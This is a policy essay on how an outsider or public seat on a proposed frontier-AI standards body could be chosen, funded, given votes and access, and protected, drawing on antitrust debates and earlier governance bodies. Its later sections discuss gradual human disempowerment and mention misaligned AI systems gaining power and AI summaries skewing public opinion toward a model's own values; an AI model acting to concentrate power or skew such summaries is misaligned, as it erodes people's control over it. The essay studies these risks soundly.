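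Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman thought the labs could begin without one, though Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to put an antitrust exemption into a defence bill.

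Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and antitrust exemptions, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. The Trump administration saw the exemption request as an attempt to keep rivals out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

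Others doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them several ways to work together on safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether current law is enough or agencies should issue clearer guidance. Labs can probably share information about dangerous flaws and agree on common tests lawfully if they keep prices and release plans out of the discussion, but a joint cap on capabilities is much riskier legally.

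Austin thinks the accord works as a "soft antitrust waiver", because the president has approved the companies' regular meetings. But it isn't a law, so it doesn't stop customers from suing, and it doesn't fully protect the companies from the government. The day after the signing, Ferguson revealed that the FTC was investigating several of the signatories, and Trump soon appointed him to the AI task force. Austin worries that the administration can now tolerate the cooperation it likes and threaten the rest. The rest could include a slowdown that most of the public wanted.

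### The Partnership on AI

AI companies have shared a board with outsiders before. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice with researchers and campaigners. Companies provided much of the money, but non-profits had as many board seats.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It said that civil society's role was shrinking, and that it hadn't seen membership change the companies' attitudes or lead them to consult campaigners systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition that allows mass surveillance, while some member companies sold facial recognition.

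The Partnership's organisers have presented it as a place to work out shared recommendations, not as a lobby or a regulator. By that standard, Access Now was asking for something the Partnership never offered. But it also means the non-profits' equal seats on the board gave them half the votes on recommendations that any company could ignore.

One of the board's outsiders has also since become an insider. In 2017 Dario Amodei sat in the non-profit half of the board as a researcher at OpenAI, which was still a non-profit. He now runs one of the companies that the next standards body is supposed to check.

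### The EU's code of practice

The European Union involved far more people in drawing up its code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The code explains how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote the drafts, and nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, commented on them. The European Commission organised the work and published the final version in July 2025.

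That April, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, alleged that the companies had privileged access. Model developers had their own workshops with the experts drafting the code, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. If a two-hour meeting were divided equally, each of 1,000 people would have about seven seconds to speak, compared with eight minutes for each of 15 companies.

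The Commission had announced the workshops in advance and promised to give the minutes to all participants. Its reason for holding them was that the code was mainly for these companies. That is a fair reason to ask companies what is practical, but a weaker one for giving them more time to argue about which risks the code should cover, since other people would bear many of those risks.

A later draft did make it optional for companies to assess some risks, such as large-scale discrimination. The critics blamed lobbying, but the experts may also have thought that the code should focus on the most extreme dangers. The companies didn't get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts the code among the foundations for an American system. Without a law behind it, a similar American code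 would leave a company that refused to sign with no duties, whereas Meta still has to obey the AI Act.

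## What would an outsider seat need in order to matter in an AI agreement?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic haven't announced a board for their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, so they could still give the public a seat on it. How much the holder could change would depend on the seat's rules, starting with who fills it.

### Who chooses the holder, and who pays?

FINRA's board picks its own public governors, and ICANN ended users' elections after voters chose some of its critics. Both cases suggest that insiders should have no say in who holds an outsider seat or when that person leaves. This is harder to arrange in AI because almost everyone is affected, so there is no list of members who could vote. Many of the people who understand the technology have worked for the labs or may want to, and a lab can offer a troublesome representative a very well-paid job.

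In 2023 Anthropic tried one answer inside its own company by setting up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and would eventually choose most of its directors. But Anthropic picked the first trustees, and under the original design a large enough majority of shareholders could change the rules without the trustees' consent.

A body that several labs share could do better by letting organisations with real memberships, such as consumer associations and unions, each fill a seat for a fixed term. Only the organisation that filled a seat could remove its representative. A two-year ban on working for a lab afterwards would make job offers less tempting, though it would also put off some good candidates.

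Even well-chosen outsiders can be too few. In *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026), a member of the Canadian government's AI strategy task force writes that only four of its 30 members focused on safety.

The holder also needs money that insiders can't take away. American utility advocates often get theirs from a charge set by law. An AI representative would need more money than most of these advocates, because testing a frontier model takes computing power and researchers who could earn very high salaries at the labs.

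In a July 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare labs that fund their own evaluators to the companies that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They would keep AI companies' money from influencing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", but would let the labs pay for shared testing tools.

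Taken literally, their rule would exclude even a compulsory levy on the labs, which is probably too strict. A levy of one cent on every $100 of revenue would raise $1 million a year from a lab with revenue of $10 billion, and the lab couldn't stop paying because it disliked a decision. But a levy needs a law, so foundations could pay sooner, although some of the biggest donors to AI safety work have also invested in AI labs.

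### What may the holder see, publish and enforce?

In Boudreau's Bangladesh experiment, the Alliance's records showed safety checks that factories had never done. An outsider to an AI agreement who receives only summaries could miss the same kind of error.

The labs now decide which outside testers to let in, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen and colleagues want the labs to promise funding and access together for several years, so that they can't quietly withdraw either one. The access would include unreleased models that a lab uses internally. The leading labs have stronger models than the ones they sell, so a representative who saw only released models would learn about the riskiest systems late or not at all.

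An outsider who sees a problem also has to be able to make it public. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers and police cameras, announced that it was developing Taser-equipped drones to stop school shootings. A majority of its AI ethics board had recently advised against even a limited trial with police. Nine members resigned and publicly explained why, and Axon paused the project. The board's advice wasn't binding, but its members could embarrass the company by speaking out. They could do this only once, because their resignations ended the board.

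Some findings about AI would be dangerous to publish, such as exactly how a model broke into a network. But the public doesn't need those details to understand that a lab released a model that had failed a test. The rules could let the holder of the outsider seat publish the decision, the vote and the reasons for a dissent within a few days, while keeping the technical details secret.

A right to sue would need to work much faster than it usually does. The Bangladesh Accord's unions waited 15 months for a settlement, while Hassabis proposes that labs submit their models at most 30 days before release. An outsider would therefore need an arbitrator who could order a short delay within days, and the labs would have to sign a contract giving the arbitrator this power. The White House accord is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it.

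### A board with nine seats

Suppose the standards body has a board of nine, with four seats for labs, three for technical experts and two for public representatives. The labs and the experts all support a proposal, and both public representatives oppose it.

| Rule | What a proposal needs | Can the public representatives block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 votes of 9 | No, it has 7 |
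| Two thirds | 6 votes of 9 | No, it has 7 |
| Consent of each group | A majority of the labs, of the experts and of the public representatives | Yes |
| Veto over listed market terms | 5 votes, plus public consent if it contains a listed term | Yes, if it contains one |

The two-thirds rule could make the public weaker than a simple majority would, although it sounds more protective. If each group votes as a bloc, any two groups can pass a proposal under a simple majority, so each has a third of the power by the Shapley-Shubik method. Under a two-thirds rule, the experts and the public together have only five of the six votes they need, so nothing can pass if all the labs oppose it. The labs' share of the power therefore rises to two thirds, and the public's falls to a sixth.

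Public representatives who can win over the experts should therefore prefer a simple majority. If the experts usually side with the labs, the public has no power under either rule. The experts could easily do so without being bribed, since researchers who study frontier models depend on the labs for access and often for jobs. The public could block the other seven members by numbers alone only if decisions required eight votes, and then any two labs could block every decision too.

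Requiring each group's consent solves this problem, but it could let a single person stop the whole board. With only two public representatives, one refusal leaves their group without a majority. The labs could also veto tests they found too strict, just as timber companies can veto stricter rules at the Forest Stewardship Council.

A narrower veto would cover only listed market terms, which could include prices, limits on supply, rules that keep smaller developers out, and clauses that shift the cost of accidents to users. Suppose the labs proposed to delay their next models for a month while they fixed a security flaw, and not to cut prices in the meantime. Five votes could pass the delay, but the price clause would need the public representatives' consent. Their consent wouldn't make the clause legal, since antitrust law would still apply.

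A long delay is harder to classify because it is both a safety measure and a limit on what customers can buy. The board could allow delays of up to 60 days by ordinary vote and require public consent for anything longer. Someone other than the labs would have to settle disputes about what the list covers.

If the danger is that the labs agree to do too little, the public representatives need the power to put a proposal on the agenda, make every member vote on it openly, and publish the result. A veto wouldn't be enough, because it can't make the labs adopt a test they don't want.

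### Who represents people in other countries?

If one of the two public seats went to someone from outside the United States, that person would speak for about 96% of the world's population. Supply-chain bodies have rarely managed to include people who live far away, and the problem is bigger for AI because a lab can release a model in most countries on the same day.

Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest organisations. They expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. That gives those governments some leverage, because a certificate is worth less to a lab if it doesn't count in large foreign markets.

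Kenya or Bangladesh would have much less leverage, and neither could count on a seat reserved for allies. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, OpenAI's Sam Altman wants a US-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies and use access to frontier models to make them comply. A poor country that needs the models might have to accept the forum's terms whether or not it helped write them.

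The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes a proposal to link local public discussions around the world to global AI meetings. This could bring in people whom no government represents well, though their role would be closer to advising than to voting. People abroad would probably gain more from a right to complain in their own language and receive an answer, which few supply-chain bodies offer.

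### Two proposals

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would split the work of a standards body among three separately funded organisations: one to write the safety specifications, one to build the testing tools, and one to evaluate the models. They rely on this split more than on board seats, and call it an answer to "what board composition alone has never delivered".

The evaluators would be institutions with a record of serving the public. One suggested pairing is RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which defends civil rights. The proposal would also protect money for assessing effects on rights such as privacy, on the grounds that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear. Since models keep changing, the body would certify a lab's processes and continuous monitoring instead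 of one model's score on one day.

FINRA's record gives some support to this approach, since the SEC's separate authority seems to protect investors more than the public governors do. Splitting the work also means a lab would have to influence several organisations to get a weak test and a lenient evaluation. But evaluators can only report what they find. Someone still has to decide whether a bad result stops a release, and the article doesn't give public interest groups a set share of that decision.

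In the October article on the Authority, Mackenzie Austin argues that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. Austin objects that a few executives and officials are making decisions in private meetings without political accountability. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development.

These requirements are more useful for testing a proposed seat than for designing one. A consumer representative who has to keep everything secret would make a board more representative but not more transparent. A representative whom no outside group can remove isn't accountable to the public, however well they vote.

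### Can a board with outsiders keep secrets and act quickly?

Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every frontier lab's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and each extra person who sees the results adds some risk. They propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings that stay confidential between the body and the lab, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want to define these levels before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set a limit.

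This would still leave a representative with a security clearance unable to discuss the most serious findings with the people they represent. If there were two public seats, one holder could have a clearance and the other could speak more freely without one. The holder with the clearance could at least confirm that information was being kept secret for security reasons and not to protect a lab from embarrassment.

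The labs may also need to act together within hours, for example if a model starts breaking into other companies' systems. The rules could let them act at once but make any joint measure expire after 14 days unless the full board approves it. The labs shouldn't be able to renew a measure without that approval, because a temporary exception can last, as ICANN's postponed accountability review shows.

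Ordinary members of the public may not understand AI well enough to vote on technical questions, so they would need paid advisers who don't work for the labs. Price clauses and rules that exclude competitors don't require much knowledge of machine learning, and a consumer lawyer may understand them better than a computer scientist does.

A rival company could also pose as the public. Steel pipe makers once packed a standards meeting to keep plastic pipes out of the electrical code. Similarly, a developer could fund a "consumer group" to fight a safety test it disliked, and a lab could fund one to get friendly representatives. Groups that hold a seat should have to publish their funding, and the rules could exclude any that get more than, say, 5% of it from AI developers. This would shut out some honest groups, because AI companies fund many universities and non-profits. Smaller developers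 often have good objections, but they should raise them openly, through a seat or hearing of their own.

The most serious objection is that a public veto could stop a measure that would have prevented a disaster. If wrongly blocking a safety measure does 100 units of harm and letting through a bad market term does 5, the veto is worth having only if it stops more than 20 bad terms for every good safety measure it blocks. A general veto might well fail this test, which is a strong reason to restrict it to market terms. The labs could still attach a price clause to an urgent safety measure to pressure the public representatives into accepting both, so the board should vote on the two separately.

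### Would laws, courts or citizens' assemblies work better?

Some critics would focus on checks that don't depend on an invitation from the labs. Antitrust agencies acted against the washing powder cartel and the North Carolina dentists without a seat, but only after customers had paid higher prices for years. Antitrust law also can't restrain labs that compete too recklessly.

Legislatures can deal with both problems. ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* proposes that a regulator set minimum safety standards for a handful of well-resourced frontier developers, while states remain free to go further. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The deadline would give outsiders a chance to demand changes, but it would also free the companies from the rules if Congress did nothing.

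In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the rules for AI. The missing measures include legal powers to access models and stop dangerous activity, compulsory incident reports, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. A seat on a private board does not by itself provide any of these.

Axios reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei also prefers a public authority, a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a model's release from its first day. But critics fear that large labs would shape the rules of any such system to suit themselves, because they have the lawyers and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process and start-ups don't. Insiders can capture a public agency too, so creating one doesn't remove the reason for an outsider seat.

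Another approach is to make decisions easier to challenge. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that because people disagree about what the public interest requires, companies' arrangements for governing AI must be open to public challenge. This avoids choosing one group to speak for everyone. Public challenge works only if people learn about a decision in time and someone has the power to reverse it.

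The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), proposing a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both labs and governments. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen largely by lottery hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Members have no organisation to protect and usually no career in the field, so insiders would find them harder to win over in advance. An assembly is also better suited than a board of computer scientists to decide how much risk people should accept.

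Assemblies still need someone to act on their recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly's work on abortion led to a referendum in 2018, and voters repealed the constitutional ban. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024) offers a scale for judging how democratic such decision-making is, which could help the public tell a real transfer of power from a consultation.

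American communities have begun to experiment with public input on AI. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* mentions a civic assembly in Snohomish, but also warns that organisations found it easy to keep the first public input efforts away from their main decisions.

AI could combine the views of far more people than fit in a room. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* defends this idea by noting that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. But it also reports that the values of leading AI models are often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. An AI summary of public opinion could therefore lean towards the model's own values.

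Laws and courts are stronger than a seat wherever they apply, but legislators and judges often don't know what the labs are discussing. A representative who reads the drafts can warn legislators and judges before the agreement takes effect. The seat, laws and courts therefore work better together, as long as the labs can't use the seat as an argument against legislation.

### What backs a seat if AI can do the work?

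Workers got their places on boards and at the ILO partly because they had bargaining power. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), industrial democracy in North America and Europe rested on independent unions, collective bargaining and the economic leverage of strikes, with works councils and board seats added in some countries. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, describes a "thin veneer" view that democracy and welfare exist because people could otherwise withhold their work or revolt.

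Suppose the insiders would lose 30 units by respecting a public veto, and 100 from the strike that would follow if they ignored it. They would respect the veto. If AI can do 80% of the strikers' work, they would lose only 20 from the strike, so they would do better to ignore the veto. The holder of the seat would then have lost most of their influence, even though the rules of the seat hadn't changed.

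Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this reasoning to society as a whole. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need human participation. As AI replaces human work and thinking, that need fades, and formal controls such as voting and consumer choice may weaken too. Losses in one area can speed up losses in another, because economic power shapes politics and culture. They think humans could permanently lose influence even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

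*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to countries whose governments get most of their revenue from oil. Such governments depend less on their citizens' work, so they have less reason to look after them. Oil states vary widely, however. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive this change if they are already strong.

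In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that a lone individual already has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against them, with or without AI. He says this rarely happens because the powerful don't collude much, and he expects AI systems in different countries to collude little as well. He may be right about society in general, but agreements among AI labs and governments are a form of the coordination he considers rare, so his argument is less reassuring about them.

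Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people will still own capital when they no longer earn wages. AI could invest their money, and governments could tax AI systems' income. He thinks a few owners, executives and officials are much more likely to gain extreme power than all humans are to lose power, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He also expects people to have time to respond, since the change would be gradual.

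Davidson has a good objection to the claim that all humanity will lose control. Outsiders can take little reassurance from it, because the people he expects to stay powerful are mostly the insiders in AI agreements. Someone with no savings and no job would depend on the insiders' goodwill or on taxes the insiders had accepted.

How much value human work will lose is also uncertain. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham points out that Kulveit and colleagues' chart of collapsing wages comes from one of several scenarios by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. That scenario assumes a limit to how complex useful tasks can get, so machines eventually do them all. In another, task complexity has no limit, and people keep their share of income, at least at first.

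If strikes lose their force, votes are the obvious replacement. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Qureshi describes the fear that elections and laws could formally continue but have little effect on a group that no longer needs other people to carry out its plans. The disagreement is partly about whether officials obey the law because they need the public's work or because courts, habits and armed forces hold them to it. Past cases can't settle this, since every government has needed large numbers of people to work for it.

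People may also be able to withhold information. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) suggests that they could pool it and bargain over it together, much as a union bargains over labour. For example, doctors might refuse to share new case records unless a lab accepted outside testing. This would help people whose knowledge the labs still need, but it wouldn't do much about data the labs already have, and it would become less effective as AI systems produced more of their own data.

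Timing is therefore important. IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* calls for rebuilding workers' power in response to AI, and the token tax proposal depends on governments passing the tax while they still have a reason to. Outsiders who want a veto, public money and a right to sue are also better placed to demand them while labs still need employees, paying customers and permission to build data centres. A right they win now could later lapse, but the insiders would have to repeal or break it, which is harder to do quietly than never granting it.
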